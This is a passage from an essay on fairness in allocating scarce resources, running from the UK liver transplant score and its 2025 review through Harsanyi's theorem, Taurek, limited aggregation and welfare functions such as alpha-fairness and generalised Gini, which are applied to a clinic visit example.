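The four versions with the highest estimated totals all put a cancer patient first for less than 10% of the livers. The team rejected all four because that share was too low for a group that made up 21% of the list. It also rejected two versions whose share was too high. The version it recommended had an estimated total about 5% lower than the score then in use, and almost the same number of deaths.

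The team had good reason to distrust its survival estimates, so the 5% may not be a real loss. But comparing a group's share of livers with its share of the list does not test whether a prediction is accurate, because a perfectly accurate score could give cancer patients a smaller share of livers than their share of the list if they gained less from transplants. In rejecting a score for a low share, the team was already judging it by something other than total gain.

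The correction also left younger patients worse off, because people with liver cancer tend to be older. Patients aged 17 to 49 made up 31% of those registered and received 28% of the transplants actually performed, but 24% in the simulation of the recommended version. The paper attributes the shift towards older recipients to fairer access for cancer patients. NHS Blood and Transplant updated the score's estimates in October 2022.

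### The review of 2025

NHS Blood and Transplant then reviewed the whole scheme. The British Liver Trust, a charity, told patients that the review would decide whether to keep or change it. Seven patient groups submitted a joint response in April 2025, which appears in PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025). They accepted that fewer people were dying on the waiting list, but they objected to the five-year limit and the weight given to age, and wanted the scheme to consider patients' quality of life while they wait. One patient who waited more than three years was too ill by the second year to work or do much besides sleep on the sofa. Another had made a suicide plan. Such suffering affects the score only if it goes along with a higher risk of death.

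PSC Support's *NLOS*, a response to the draft report dated 29 September 2025, describes the main recommendations. PSC Support represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a disease of the bile ducts that often begins in early adulthood. According to the charity, the draft called for:

- a score based on need, which would include quality of life and clinical factors beyond the blood-test measure
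- an end to the use of age as an unadjusted variable
- standard "exception points" to give extra priority to patients with certain diagnoses
- a way for patients to appeal against their priority, which the charity wanted immediately
- a tool with which patients and doctors could calculate a score for themselves.

The appeals and the calculator address a complaint about poor communication, which has little to do with the formula. Sarah Meredith, the 31-year-old patient at the centre of the *Financial Times* investigation, discovered by accident that the score existed. When she asked for an explanation, the health service repeatedly told her she would not understand it.

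A score based on need would be a new objective. NHS Blood and Transplant would no longer send each liver to the patient with the largest predicted gain, so it would no longer be trying to maximise the total predicted gain. The change may be smaller in practice than it sounds, because the present score already ranks patients mostly by how soon they would die without a transplant. The bigger differences would probably come from how the new score treated age and from counting quality of life. Giving priority to people whose lives are worse is different from giving less weight to each year they live, and the latter practice raises separate questions about disability.

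The policy that took effect on 3 October 2025 still ranked patients by the Transplant Benefit Score. Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, announced that the committee had completed its review and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead the implementation. Rowe co-wrote the *Lancet* letter about cancer patients. The work could be slow, since PSC Support complained that earlier changes to the scheme had gone unimplemented for more than five years after the transplant service agreed to them.

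### What a perfect prediction would change

Suppose NHS Blood and Transplant knew exactly how long each patient would live with a given liver and without a transplant. The cancer anomaly would disappear, and so would any mistake about how quickly older patients die while they wait. Nobody would need to fill gaps in the records with published figures from other patients.

Even if the score predicted the next five years perfectly, the objection to the five-year limit would remain, because the limit leaves out most of what a young patient has to gain. Narayanan and colleagues describe this as a mismatch between the target, which is what a model predicts, and what its designers want to know. The remedy is to predict something else. Better data would help indirectly here, because the developers chose five years for lack of data.

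An American case shows the same fault with a different cause. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) studied a system that health providers used to pick patients for extra care. It was meant to find the patients with the greatest need, but it predicted what each patient's care would cost. Because the US health system spends less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, a Black patient had to be sicker than a white patient to get the same score. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing this gap would raise the share of Black patients among those selected automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

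Even if the system had predicted cost perfectly, the bias would have remained, because the difference in spending was real. To fix it, the designers had to predict illness instead of cost, but they could keep the goal of sending help to the sickest patients.

Other complaints about the liver scheme would remain even if it predicted the right quantity perfectly, because they are about who should come first. In 2015 the patient group argued that younger patients had not yet had the chance to live their lives. Trivedi reported that patients found the scheme especially unfair because younger people were often born with liver disease or developed it as children, while older people more often developed it through drinking.

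Narayanan and colleagues argue that predictive systems build in a utilitarian view of ethics, because totals are easier to calculate than what people deserve. This fairly describes how the scheme developed, but a system can use predictions without maximising a total. Before 2018, centres ranked patients by need using a blood-test score, which was also a statistical formula. Narayanan and colleagues suggest keeping the prediction and adding a constraint on recipients' ages. They leave room for the utilitarian approach, but think a health service should adopt it only after a democratic debate.

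If the scheme counted whole lifetimes and predicted them perfectly, the younger patient in the invented example would get the liver, because that patient would gain 27.6 years and the older patient 11.3. The older patient would then die within nine months unless another liver became available. That patient could object only that someone else's larger gain should not have decided who got the liver, since the scheme would have no faulty estimate or arbitrary time limit to blame.

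## Is it right to add up benefits across people?

A patient who is denied a donor liver because someone else would gain more years from it can object to adding up benefits across people, even if every prediction is right. For a long time, defenders of adding had little to say in reply. Jeremy Bentham, the philosopher who popularized utilitarianism, told readers to add up an act's good and bad effects on everyone concerned. But Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, finds no argument in Bentham for adding these effects rather than combining them in some other way. The economist John Harsanyi published such an argument in 1955.

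### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi's argument starts from risk. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) explains it with two people, Ann and Bob, who are to receive some fruit. Both like bananas most and coconuts least, so for each of them a banana has a utility of 1 and a coconut 0. If an apple is exactly as good for Ann as a 60% chance of a banana and a 40% chance of a coconut, its utility for her is 0.6.

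In expected utility theory, the value of a risky prospect is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The theory follows from four axioms. The most disputed is independence, which requires that if one prospect is better than another, it remains better when the same chance of a third prospect is mixed into both.

The theorem has three premises:

1. What is good for each person follows expected utility theory.
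2. What is good overall, for everyone taken together, follows it too.
3. If one prospect is at least as good as another for everybody, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for somebody, it is better overall.

Economists call the third premise the ex ante Pareto principle. It is "ex ante" because it compares people's prospects before chance has played out. Together, the premises imply that overall goodness is a sum of individual utilities, each multiplied by a positive weight.

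To see why, suppose a strawberry has a utility of 0.8 for Bob. We want to find x, the overall value of giving Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry. Overall value is 0 when both get coconuts and 1 when both get bananas. Let w be the overall value when Ann gets a banana and Bob a coconut, and v the overall value when Ann gets a coconut and Bob a banana.

If Bob gets a coconut whatever happens, only Ann's prospects vary, so by the third premise the overall ranking must agree with hers. An apple for Ann is then as good overall as a 60% chance of a banana for her, which makes it worth 0.6w. By the same reasoning, a strawberry for Bob while Ann gets a coconut is worth 0.8v. Now compare two ways of using a coin:

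| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First toss | Apple for Ann, strawberry for Bob | Coconuts for both |
| Second toss | Apple for Ann, coconut for Bob | Coconut for Ann, strawberry for Bob |

Under either toss, Ann has an even chance of an apple or a coconut, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut. Each toss is equally good for both of them, so the third premise makes the two equally good overall. The first is worth half of x. The second is worth half of 0.6w plus half of 0.8v. Therefore

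x = 0.6w + 0.8v

which is Ann's utility times one weight plus Bob's utility times another.

The three premises don't require w and v to be equal. Mongin and Pivato note in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty* that Harsanyi acknowledged this in 1955. He later proposed rescaling people's utilities until the weights matched, but none of the premises justifies that step. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk instead add a premise of impartiality, under which two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. If Ann and Bob would be equally well off with a banana, and equally well off with a coconut, then w and v must both be 0.5, and x is 0.7.

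Another way to fix the weights is relative utilitarianism, which sets each person's worst outcome at 0 and best outcome at 1. Karni and Weymark (2024) build on Harsanyi's theorem to support it. This approach treats everyone alike in one sense, but it gives someone with only a slightly better meal at stake as much weight as someone whose life is at stake. In a second theorem, Harsanyi considered what a rational and sympathetic observer would choose with an equal chance of turning out to be any of the people affected. The equal chances produce equal weights. The philosopher John Rawls imagined a similar choice, but thought that people who did not know their own position would protect the worst one.

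The first premise is a standard account of rational choice, even if real people often depart from it. The second is easier to doubt, and the economist Peter Diamond rejected it because it gives no weight to offering people a fair chance. Rüger (2020) points out in *Essays in the Ethics of Distribution* that rejecting the third has a drawback, because the planner must then sometimes overrule the people they are choosing for. Rüger still thinks the most plausible way to resist adding up benefits is to reject the second or third premise for the sake of equality.

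The theorem also requires everyone to use the same probabilities. According to Mongin and Pivato, no overall ranking can satisfy all the premises if two people value outcomes differently, disagree about how likely the outcomes are, and agree in ranking at least one pair of prospects. A planner who applies one set of predictions to everybody avoids the contradiction, but the resulting sum reflects the planner's forecasts rather than the patients'.

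### What the theorem adds up

The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that Harsanyi had shown how to add utilities, while utilitarians want to add well-being, which may differ from utility. Utility might, for instance, be the square root of well-being, so that each further unit of well-being adds less utility than the one before. In the example from Fan and colleagues, one policy gives 10 units of well-being to one user and none to another, and a second gives 4 to each. The utilities then add up to about 3.2 for the first policy and 4 for the second. A planner who adds these utilities with equal weight satisfies all three premises but picks the second policy, which has less total well-being.

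Whether a person's utility curves in this way depends on how much risk it is good for them to take. Suppose two patients would each be better off with four more years for certain than with an even chance of ten years or none. Tossing a coin to decide who gets ten years would be worse for both than four years each, so by the third premise it would be worse overall. By impartiality, it makes no difference who wins the toss, so giving four years to each is also better than giving ten years to one of them outright, even though the total is eight years instead of ten.

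Gustafsson and Kowalczyk accept Sen's point and think this link between risk and inequality makes the theorem important. The theorem leads to utilitarianism if it is best to be neutral about risk to one's own well-being, and to a view that gives priority to the worse off if it is best to be cautious. A full defence of the plain sum would therefore have to show that a guaranteed life of moderate well-being is no better for someone than an even chance of twice that well-being or none.

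They concede that this seems implausible at first. They suggest that Harsanyi's premises, together with impartiality, force everyone to have the same attitude to risk, and that risk neutrality then stands out because it is symmetrical. Symmetry is a fairly weak reason to choose neutrality, since a cautious patient can ask why the shared attitude should not be caution.

Greaves offers a different defence. She doubts the objection's assumption that well-being already comes in definite amounts, which utility could measure correctly or incorrectly. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk borrow her comparison with boxes in a warehouse. It may be obvious which of two boxes is bigger, but "twice as big" could refer to the length of a side, the area of a face or the volume. Greaves argues that "twice as much well-being" was unclear in the same way before economists had a theory of risk. On this view, Harsanyi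 needed only to choose a way to measure well-being and show that amounts measured that way add up, and he did both.

Sen would answer that people can judge the size of a gain by introspection, without thinking about gambles. Other methods of measurement also rely on assumptions. One is to ask people how many years in a given state are worth one year in good health, which assumes that an extra year adds the same amount however many years a person has already had. Another is to ask how many people one would have to help a little to match helping one person a lot. This method can't justify adding up benefits across people, because it already assumes that they add up.

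Even if Greaves is right, the defence covers only a sum of utilities. The Transplant Benefit Score adds up days of life, and the clinic adds up weeks in which patients take their medicine. A designer who appeals to Harsanyi to justify those sums would have to show that each day or week adds the same utility, no matter who gets it or how many that person already has.

### The distinction between persons

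Rawls's objection would apply whatever scale one chose. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971) he wrote that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. It can be reasonable for one person to accept a loss for the sake of a larger gain, as when someone visits the dentist, because the same person experiences both.
2. Utilitarianism extends this rule to society and accepts a loss to one person whenever others gain more.
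3. In society, the person who loses may get none of the gain.
4. So the reason that made the loss acceptable within one life does not make it acceptable between lives.

Chappell and Meissner (2023), in *The Separateness of Persons Objection*, reply that this objection defeats only the argument for utilitarianism that treats society as a single large person. Harsanyi did not argue that way. But his second premise requires the overall ranking to obey the same axioms as one person's ranking, and a follower of Rawls could reasonably ask why it should.

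Robert Nozick's version of the objection is that someone who makes a sacrifice for others has only one life and gets nothing back that outweighs the loss. Chappell and Meissner answer that almost everyone accepts some uncompensated losses, such as taxes on high incomes that pay for benefits to people in need. The philosopher David Brink has noted that Rawls's own theory imposes such losses too. Nozick's complaint also fits the clinic case less well, because the clinic does not take anything from D to give to A. It fits better when one person is used as a means to help another, which raises questions about rights.

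Another version of the objection is that adding treats people as interchangeable. Chappell's *The Separateness of Persons* (2012) illustrates this with Connie, who has enough anti-venom for only one of two poison victims. Since the total will be the same either way, Connie doesn't care which one she saves, as if she were choosing between a $20 bill and two tens. Chappell agrees that something is wrong with Connie but denies that adding is to blame, because one can weigh two things against each other and still value each for its own sake. Chappell and Meissner give the example of an art lover who smothers a fire with one painting to save five others. The art lover thinks the sacrifice is worthwhile but still regrets losing that particular painting.

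This is a good answer to the charge that utilitarians must be indifferent to individuals. But it does little for someone whom the sum leaves out, because it changes how the planner should feel without changing what the planner should do. If someone like the art lover ran the clinic, they would regret D's situation every week but still visit A and B instead.

In *Separate people have independent value* (2025), Chappell argues that someone who adds up benefits can respect separate people better than someone who cares only about the worst-off position. The paper compares Amy, who wants each person to flourish and is more troubled the more people suffer, with Jim, whose only moral desire is that the worst-off position be less bad. Jim stops caring about someone's suffering as soon as he finds someone who is worse off. This is an objection to caring only about the worst-off position. But a person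 can want everybody to flourish, as Amy does, and still think that someone's desperate need should sometimes come before a larger total.

Norcross (2008), in *Two Dogmas of Deontology*, splits the objection to adding up benefits across people into two claims. The first is that benefits to different people do not add up to a better outcome, which Norcross considers untenable. The second is that even if they do, it may be wrong to act on the total. Norcross replies that this second claim relies on moral distinctions that almost all defenders of consequentialism (the family of theories, including utilitarianism, that judge acts by their outcomes) reject. That explains why the claim doesn't persuade consequentialists, but it gives someone who accepts those distinctions no reason to reject the claim.

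Hirose (2013), in *Aggregation and the Separateness of Persons*, examines several readings of the phrase and argues that none of them justifies giving up aggregation, the combining of different people's gains and losses. Part of the confusion is that aggregation covers much more than the plain sum. Hirose gives a formula for two people with well-being w₁ and w₂:

½(w₁ + w₂) − ¼|w₁ − w₂|

One formula scores an outcome for two people by taking their average well-being and subtracting a quarter of the gap between them. An outcome of 10 and 0 scores 2.5, while an outcome of 4 and 4 scores 4, so the formula favours the equal outcome even though it combines both people's well-being into one number. Brink (2020), in *Consequentialism, the separateness of persons, and aggregation*, argues that the separateness-of-persons objection may apply to some forms of utilitarianism but does not apply to consequentialists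 who value fair distribution in itself. Brink holds that the separateness of persons raises the question of when to aggregate but does not answer it, and defends aggregating selectively.

Fischer (2024), in *Consequentialism and the separateness of persons*, thinks these replies are too easy on consequentialism because they address parts of the theory that its supporters can change. Fischer objects to judging acts by outcomes at all. An outcome often affects many people, so anyone who decides by comparing outcomes has already grouped those people together. Neither giving extra weight to the worse off nor using Hirose's formula would remove this problem.

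If Fischer is right, the objection is much harder to avoid but offers less guidance on how to divide scarce help. A health worker with two visits and four patients has to choose a plan for all four. The worker could start from what each patient can claim instead of from which overall result is best, but would still need a rule for settling conflicts between the claims.

### Whether numbers count

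Taurek's *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977) challenged adding up benefits across people, even when each person stands to lose the same thing. In the central case, as restated in Lawlor's *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities*, six people will die without a drug. One of them, David, needs all of it, and each of the other five needs only a fifth of it. Most people would save the five, but Taurek denied that anyone is obliged to.

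Each death is a terrible loss to the person who dies, but no one suffers five deaths. As Taurek wrote, "Suffering is not additive in this way," and many people's minor headaches do not add up to anyone's migraine. Taurek said that if he had to choose between saving one person and saving five others, he would toss a coin, which would give each of the six an even chance of living. Later writers have often treated this as a rule for everyone, although he presented it as what he himself would do.

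One of Taurek's arguments concerns two strangers, one who could die and one who could lose an arm. Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, sets it out in two premises. The first is that the person whose arm is at risk would be allowed to save it if the choice were theirs. The second is that the rest of us ought to do whatever that person ought to do. It follows that we have no duty to save the life instead of the arm. Parfit asks whether some difference between us and the arm's owner might make the second premise false. An obvious difference is that the arm is theirs, and people may be free to favour themselves in ways that an impartial planner is not.

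The philosopher T. M. Scanlon generally resists adding up benefits across people, but he gives a reason to count numbers when the losses are equal. Suppose a rescuer can save either one person or two others. If the rescuer would treat the choice the same way with only one person on each side, the additional person can complain that their life made no difference. Scanlon therefore lets the additional person break the tie. Chappell thinks this gives that person too little weight, because each person's life should count in full, not only to break ties.

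When losses are unequal, a follower of Taurek might compare people in pairs and choose whatever makes the largest individual loss as small as possible. This method adds nothing up, and Taurek called it natural. But *Counting the Numbers Fairly* (2012) suggests that some of its implications are "unnatural". One difficulty appears with three possible outcomes for three people:

| Outcome | Tom | Dick | Harriet |
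|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Harriet loses 2 if B is chosen over A, while Tom and Dick lose only 1 each if A is chosen over B, so the method ranks A above B. For the same reason, it ranks B above C and C above A. The ranking is circular, although the three outcomes contain exactly the same levels of well-being and differ only in who has which.

### One hour of agony against many small pleasures

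Someone can agree that five deaths are worse than one and still think that no number of trivial benefits should outweigh a serious harm. In Scanlon's best-known example, Jones has had an accident in the transmitter room of a television station. Rescuing him at once would spare him an hour of severe pain but interrupt the broadcast of a football match that many people are watching. Most people think Jones should be rescued at once, however many viewers there are.

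If we add up benefits across people, the lost pleasure of enough viewers outweighs Jones's hour of pain. Suppose his pain counts for 10,000 units and each viewer's lost pleasure for a hundredth of a unit. One million viewers' losses would then equal Jones's pain, and by this reasoning the match should continue if there is one more viewer. Different figures would change this threshold but not remove it. Rüger calls the general principle Full Aggregation. It holds that however bad one harm is, there is some number of people whom we ought to save from a lesser harm instead.

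Chappell and Meissner report Parfit's alternative explanation, that Jones may come first because Jones is much worse off than the viewers. If so, a planner can still add up benefits across people, as long as gains to the worse off count for more. To separate the two explanations, Parfit considered cases in which the small benefits go to people who are badly off. Giving five more years of life to each of a million children with cancer seems clearly better than giving fifty more years to one adult, but a planner who always satisfied the largest single claim would choose the adult.

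That is a strong objection to refusing to add at all. But Chappell and Meissner admit that extra weight does not fully explain the judgement about Jones, because enough viewers would still outweigh his pain at any finite weight. They suggest that supporters of adding accept this and blame any remaining discomfort on our poor grasp of large numbers. People do respond in much the same way to a million and a billion, but this does not show which side is mistaken, because someone who thinks the number of viewers is irrelevant would respond that way too.

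Rüger discusses another argument for adding, which draws on Norcross and starts from the risks individuals take. Suppose a headache pill kills one user in a hundred million, and for each of a hundred million people with headaches, the relief is worth the risk. By the ex ante Pareto principle, it is better to give all of them the pill, and the expected result is one death and a hundred million cured headaches. Anyone who thinks headaches can never outweigh a death has to explain why this case is different. One answer is that everyone who takes the pill accepts the risk for their own benefit, whereas Jones would suffer for the benefit of others.

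### Limited aggregation

Limited aggregation is meant to preserve both judgements. Equal or similar claims add up, so five lives outweigh one, but claims that are too small compared with the largest one on the other side don't count. Viewers' pleasures would then never count against Jones. Rüger defends a version in which a person should get help if their claim to it is much stronger than that of anyone whose interests conflict with theirs. Otherwise, the planner should bring about the best outcome, which may well be the one with the largest sum of benefits.

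The main difficulty is consistency. Suppose a claim counts only if it is at least a tenth as large as the biggest competing claim, and a planner can prevent just one of the following:

| Harm | Size for each person | People affected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Loss of a leg | 100 | 11 | 1,100 |
| Broken finger | 10 | 121 | 1,210 |

Losing a leg is a tenth as serious as dying, so the eleven legs count against the life, and their total is greater. The planner should therefore save the legs rather than the life. Losing a finger is a tenth as serious as losing a leg, so by the same rule the planner should save the 121 fingers rather than the legs. But losing a finger is only a hundredth as serious as dying, so the fingers don't count against the life at all, and the planner should save the life rather than the fingers. Whatever the planner does, another choice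 would have been better under this rule.

The planner could consider all three options at once and ask whether anyone has a claim more than ten times as strong as the strongest rival. Nobody does, because even the person who might die has rivals who might lose a leg. The planner therefore chooses the largest total benefit and saves the fingers. If saving the legs were not an option, the planner would have to save the life instead. The person dies because the planner could also have saved the legs, even though it didn't, and that is hard to explain to them.

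Some philosophers respond to such circles by denying that "better than" must be consistent in the way that "taller than" is. Rüger instead holds that a very strong claim can rule out choosing the best outcome without changing which outcome is best. This keeps the ranking of outcomes consistent, but the right choice can still depend on which options are available. Rüger acknowledges that critics find the implications of earlier versions even worse than those the versions were designed to avoid.

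Parfit raised a further problem about repeated choices. Suppose we ought to give one person an extra year of life rather than give any number of others an extra minute each. If a community of just over a million people makes this choice once for each person, everyone gains a year. But a year contains about half a million minutes, so if each choice had gone the other way, everyone would have gained about two years. Repeating a choice that seemed to protect individuals therefore leaves them all worse off.

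The argument is relevant to a health programme, which also repeats its choices. But it requires everyone to take a turn in each role, forgoing a year once and gaining a minute all the other times. In the clinic, the choice favours the same two patients every week. D would not get small benefits from the choices that went against D, so Parfit's reason for accepting those choices would not apply.

### Large need and small benefit

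The clinic leaves D out because each visit goes to one patient and does more for A or B than it would for D, not because the clinic adds many small gains together. If the size of a claim is the size of the benefit, a planner who met the largest claims without adding any together would visit the same two patients, and so would a supporter of limited aggregation. To protect D, an opponent of adding also has to hold that being badly off makes a claim stronger. *Egalitarianism and the separateness of persons* outlines a view of this kind, in which inequality is not bad in itself but affects the strength of people's competing claims.

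Limited aggregation gives more protection to someone who would benefit greatly but at a high cost. Imagine a fifth patient, E, whose chance of taking the medicine would rise from 0.05 to 0.95 with ten hours of a health worker's time. The same ten hours would pay for twenty half-hour calls to patients who are doing fairly well, each of whom would gain 0.05. The calls add 1.0 to the total and E adds 0.9, so a planner who maximises the sum makes the calls. If claims less than a tenth as large as E's do not count, E gets the ten hours. The views compare as follows:

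| View | Two visits for A, B, C and D | E or the twenty calls |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | A and B | The calls |
| Limited aggregation, with claims measured by benefit | A and B | E |
| Priority to the lowest level, whatever the benefit | D and then A | E |
| Taurek's coin | An equal chance for each patient | An even chance for each side |

Taurek's coin toss was for people facing equal losses, so the last row extends it to people who would gain different amounts. Giving D an equal chance would mean visiting D half the time, on average. Absolute priority for the lowest level does the most for D, but it would still favor D even if a visit added almost nothing for D. Chappell and Meissner point out that, taken literally, it would rank giving a lollipop to the most miserable person on Earth above preventing a pandemic that would not affect that person.

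Under Harsanyi's theorem, a sum of utilities can still favour a worse-off person, but only if that person has lower well-being in the outcomes themselves. In the clinic there are two outcomes, taking the medicine that week or not taking it. If these are worth the same to every patient, a visit to D adds 0.10 times a fixed amount of utility, and a visit to B adds 0.30 times the same amount. Changing the curvature of the utility scale changes that amount equally for everyone, so the ranking stays the same and D's low chance of taking the medicine does not count as a reason to help D.

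D's need could count if D were in poorer health than the others and therefore gained more utility from a week of medicine. D would get B's visit only if that week added more than three times as much utility for D as for B. A planner who wants the low chance itself to count, for a patient no sicker than the rest, has to give up either Harsanyi's second premise or the equal weights.

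## Weights that favour the worse off

A designer who wants D's low chance of taking the medicine to count in D's favour can replace the plain sum with a welfare function that gives the same gain more weight when it goes to someone worse off. Most of the functions in use belong to either the alpha-fairness family, where a person's weight depends on their own return, or the generalised Gini family, where it depends on their rank among everyone else.

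### Alpha-fairness

Alpha-fairness comes from communications engineering, where it serves to divide bandwidth among the users of a network. Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues (2026), in *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning*, apply it to groups of learning systems. The designer chooses a number α (alpha) of zero or more and turns each person's return x into

U(x) = x^(1−α) / (1 − α)

At α = 1 this formula would divide by zero, so the designer uses the logarithm of x instead. Welfare is the sum of the transformed returns.

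A small gain to someone with return x then counts in proportion to 1/x^α. Suppose one person has half the return of another. A small gain to the poorer person counts the same as an equal gain to the richer one when α is 0, twice as much when α is 1, and four times as much when α is 2.

With α at 0, the formula is the plain sum of the returns. With α at 1, it sums their logarithms, which ranks policies in the same order as multiplying the returns together. Economists call that product Nash welfare, after the mathematician John Nash. As α grows without limit, the rule approaches maximin, which makes the lowest return as large as possible.

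The raw scores are hard to interpret, so *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* converts them into the units of the returns. The converted score is the return that would give the same raw score if everyone received it. For two people with returns of 2 and 8, it is 5 when α is 0, 4 when α is 1, 3.2 when α is 2, and close to 2 when α is very large.

### The generalised Gini function

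To use the generalised Gini function, a designer sorts the returns from lowest to highest and multiplies each by a weight that depends on its place in the list:

W = w₁ × lowest + w₂ × second lowest + … + w_N × highest

The weights are positive and get smaller along the list. Siddique and colleagues point out that this family also ranges from the sum, when the weights are nearly equal, to maximin, when nearly all the weight is on the lowest return. If each weight is overwhelmingly larger than the next, the result is leximin, which compares the worst-off positions first, then the second worst if those are tied, and so on.

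Hirose's formula for two people, the average minus a quarter of the gap between them, is a Gini function with weights of ¾ for the worse off and ¼ for the better off. For returns of 4 and 10, both calculations give 5.5.

A person's Gini weight depends on rank, so it can change when someone else's return changes. Suppose a planner can add 1 to the return of X, who has 1, or 1.5 to the return of Y, who has 5. Neither choice affects a third person, Z. The weights are 4 for the worst off, 3 for the middle and 1 for the best off. If Z has 3, the planner helps X, because Y is the best off and has a weight of only 1. If Z has 9, Y is in the middle and has a weight of 3, so the planner helps Y, which adds 4.5 to the weighted sum, while helping X would add only 4. Under alpha-fairness, Z's return doesn't affect the choice.

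### Principles for choosing a function

Siddique and colleagues hold that a fair solution should be efficient, impartial and equitable. Efficiency means that a policy is better if it is better for somebody and worse for nobody, and impartiality means that it doesn't matter which person gets which return. Both resemble premises used with Harsanyi's theorem. Equity, which economists call the Pigou–Dalton principle, means that moving some of a better-off person's return to a worse-off person improves the result, provided that one gains exactly what the other loses and the amount is smaller than the gap between them.

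The plain sum passes the first two tests, but it stays the same when one party gains exactly what another loses. A Gini function with positive, decreasing weights passes all three, and so does alpha-fairness with any finite α above zero, as long as the returns are positive. Maximin fails the efficiency test because its value doesn't rise when anyone but the worst off gains.

In the clinic, moving a visit from B to D takes 0.30 from B and gives D only 0.10. Because the transfer is uneven, none of the three principles settles whether it is worth making. The answer depends on how heavily the designer weights D, and a wide range of weights is consistent with the principles.

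### Priority and equality

Derek Parfit set out the moral view closest to alpha-fairness in a 1991 lecture, *Equality or Priority?* The view, now called prioritarianism, holds that benefiting people matters more the worse off they are. Parfit compared the worse off to people at high altitude, who find it harder to breathe but would have just as much trouble if nobody were lower down. In the same way, a prioritarian gives extra weight to people because they are badly off, not because others are better off. Alpha-fairness shares this feature, unlike the Gini function.

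Richard Arneson, another defender of the view, holds that a gain matters more the larger it is, the worse the person's life as a whole would otherwise go, and the less the person is to blame for that. Some patients made a similar judgement about who should get a liver first. Neither family of functions has a term for responsibility. Both take only the return as input, so they don't measure how someone's life is going as a whole. If SAHELI's designers added fairness weights to the present reward, a very poor mother who listens to every message would count as well off.

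Prioritarians often argue for their view with the levelling-down objection to equality. If inequality is bad in itself, then making the better off worse off must be an improvement in one respect, even when it helps nobody. Suppose two people have 4 and 10, and an accident reduces the 10 to 4. They are now equal, but it seems strange to say that anything has got better. A prioritarian can agree that nothing has, because nobody benefited, and still prefer to give gains to whoever is worse off.

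Larry Temkin, who defends equality, accepts that levelling down is better in one respect but denies that it has to be better overall. Hirose's formula is consistent with this view. The accident removes the 1.5 penalty for the gap but lowers the average by 3, so the score falls from 5.5 to 4.

The objection has more force against another common design. *A General Incentives-Based Framework for Fairness in Multi-agent Resource Allocation* (2025) notes that some designers measure inequality separately, for instance by the variance, and combine it with the total. If welfare were the average minus the variance, returns of 4 and 10 would score 7 − 9 = −2, and returns of 4 and 4 would score 4. A system built to maximise that score would destroy 6 of the better-off person's 10 units, if it could, rather than leave the returns at 4 and 10.

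### Maximin and Rawls

Papers on fair reinforcement learning usually credit maximin to Rawls, but he meant it for a narrower use. In *A Theory of Justice*, the rule applies to a society's basic institutions, such as its constitution and economy. It compares the lifetime prospects of social groups, and it applies only once everyone has equal basic liberties and fair opportunities. In a 1974 article, Rawls wrote that maximin was not meant for small-scale situations, such as a doctor's treatment of patients, so a clinic that wants to use it needs a different argument.

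Such an argument would have to account for people who can barely benefit, since maximin would require a visit to D every week even if the visits did almost nothing. A prioritarian who gave D's benefits a finite weight would stop the visits once D gained too little from them compared with what others could gain. Parfit thought that large enough benefits to better-off people could outweigh benefits to the worse off.

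Nash welfare has a milder form of the problem. It scores a gain by the ratio of the new return to the old one, so raising someone's chance from 0.001 to 0.002 counts as much as raising A's from 0.4 to 0.8. Few programmes could distinguish 0.001 from 0.002 in their data, so an error too small to notice could determine who gets help.

### The clinic with weights

The table applies four welfare functions to each pair of patients the health worker could visit. The returns are the four patients' chances of taking the medicine that week.

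| Patients visited | Sum | Nash welfare (product) | Lowest chance | Gini score with weights 4, 3, 2, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2.40 | 0.0448 | 0.10 | 4.90 |
| A and C | 2.25 | 0.0340 | 0.10 | 4.35 |
| A and D | 2.20 | 0.0560 | 0.20 | 4.50 |
| B and C | 2.15 | 0.0272 | 0.10 | 4.05 |
| B and D | 2.10 | 0.0448 | 0.20 | 4.20 |
| C and D | 1.95 | 0.0340 | 0.20 | 3.85 |

A health worker who maximises Nash welfare visits A and D, for a total of 2.2 instead of 2.4, because a visit doubles their chances, while it multiplies B's by 1.6 and C's by about 1.2. Nash welfare is one point on the alpha scale. D replaces B at any α above about 0.74, but at 0.5 D still gets no visit.

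Maximin requires a visit to D but does not settle who gets the second, because D remains the worst off whoever else is visited. Wasting the second visit would score just as well, which is the failure of efficiency described earlier. Leximin breaks the tie in favour of A.

The Gini function with weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1 leaves D unvisited, even though the lowest rank has four times the weight of the highest. If the health worker moves a visit from B to D, the sorted list of chances changes from 0.1, 0.7, 0.8, 0.8 to 0.2, 0.5, 0.7, 0.8. The lowest entry rises by 0.1, the second falls by 0.2 and the third falls by 0.1. The move therefore raises welfare only if

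w₁ > 2w₂ + w₃

With weights of 4, 3 and 2, the right-hand side is 8 and the left is only 4, so D does not get the visit. Siddique and colleagues made each weight half the one before. Those weights fall more steeply, but D still does not get the visit, because 1 is less than 1.25. If each weight is a fixed fraction of the one before, D gets the visit only when that fraction is below about 0.41.

C gets no visits under any of these functions. A and B both start lower than C and gain more from a visit, so any function that favours the worse off will rank them above C. Fairness weights can only help people who are badly off, so steeper weights don't address C's complaint, which is about getting nothing all year while others get 52 visits.

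Weights change the order in which people qualify for help, but they don't guarantee help to any particular person, even D. If a visit raised D's chance by 0.05 instead of 0.10, it would multiply that chance by 1.5, which is less than B's 1.6, and a health worker maximising Nash welfare would go back to visiting A and B.

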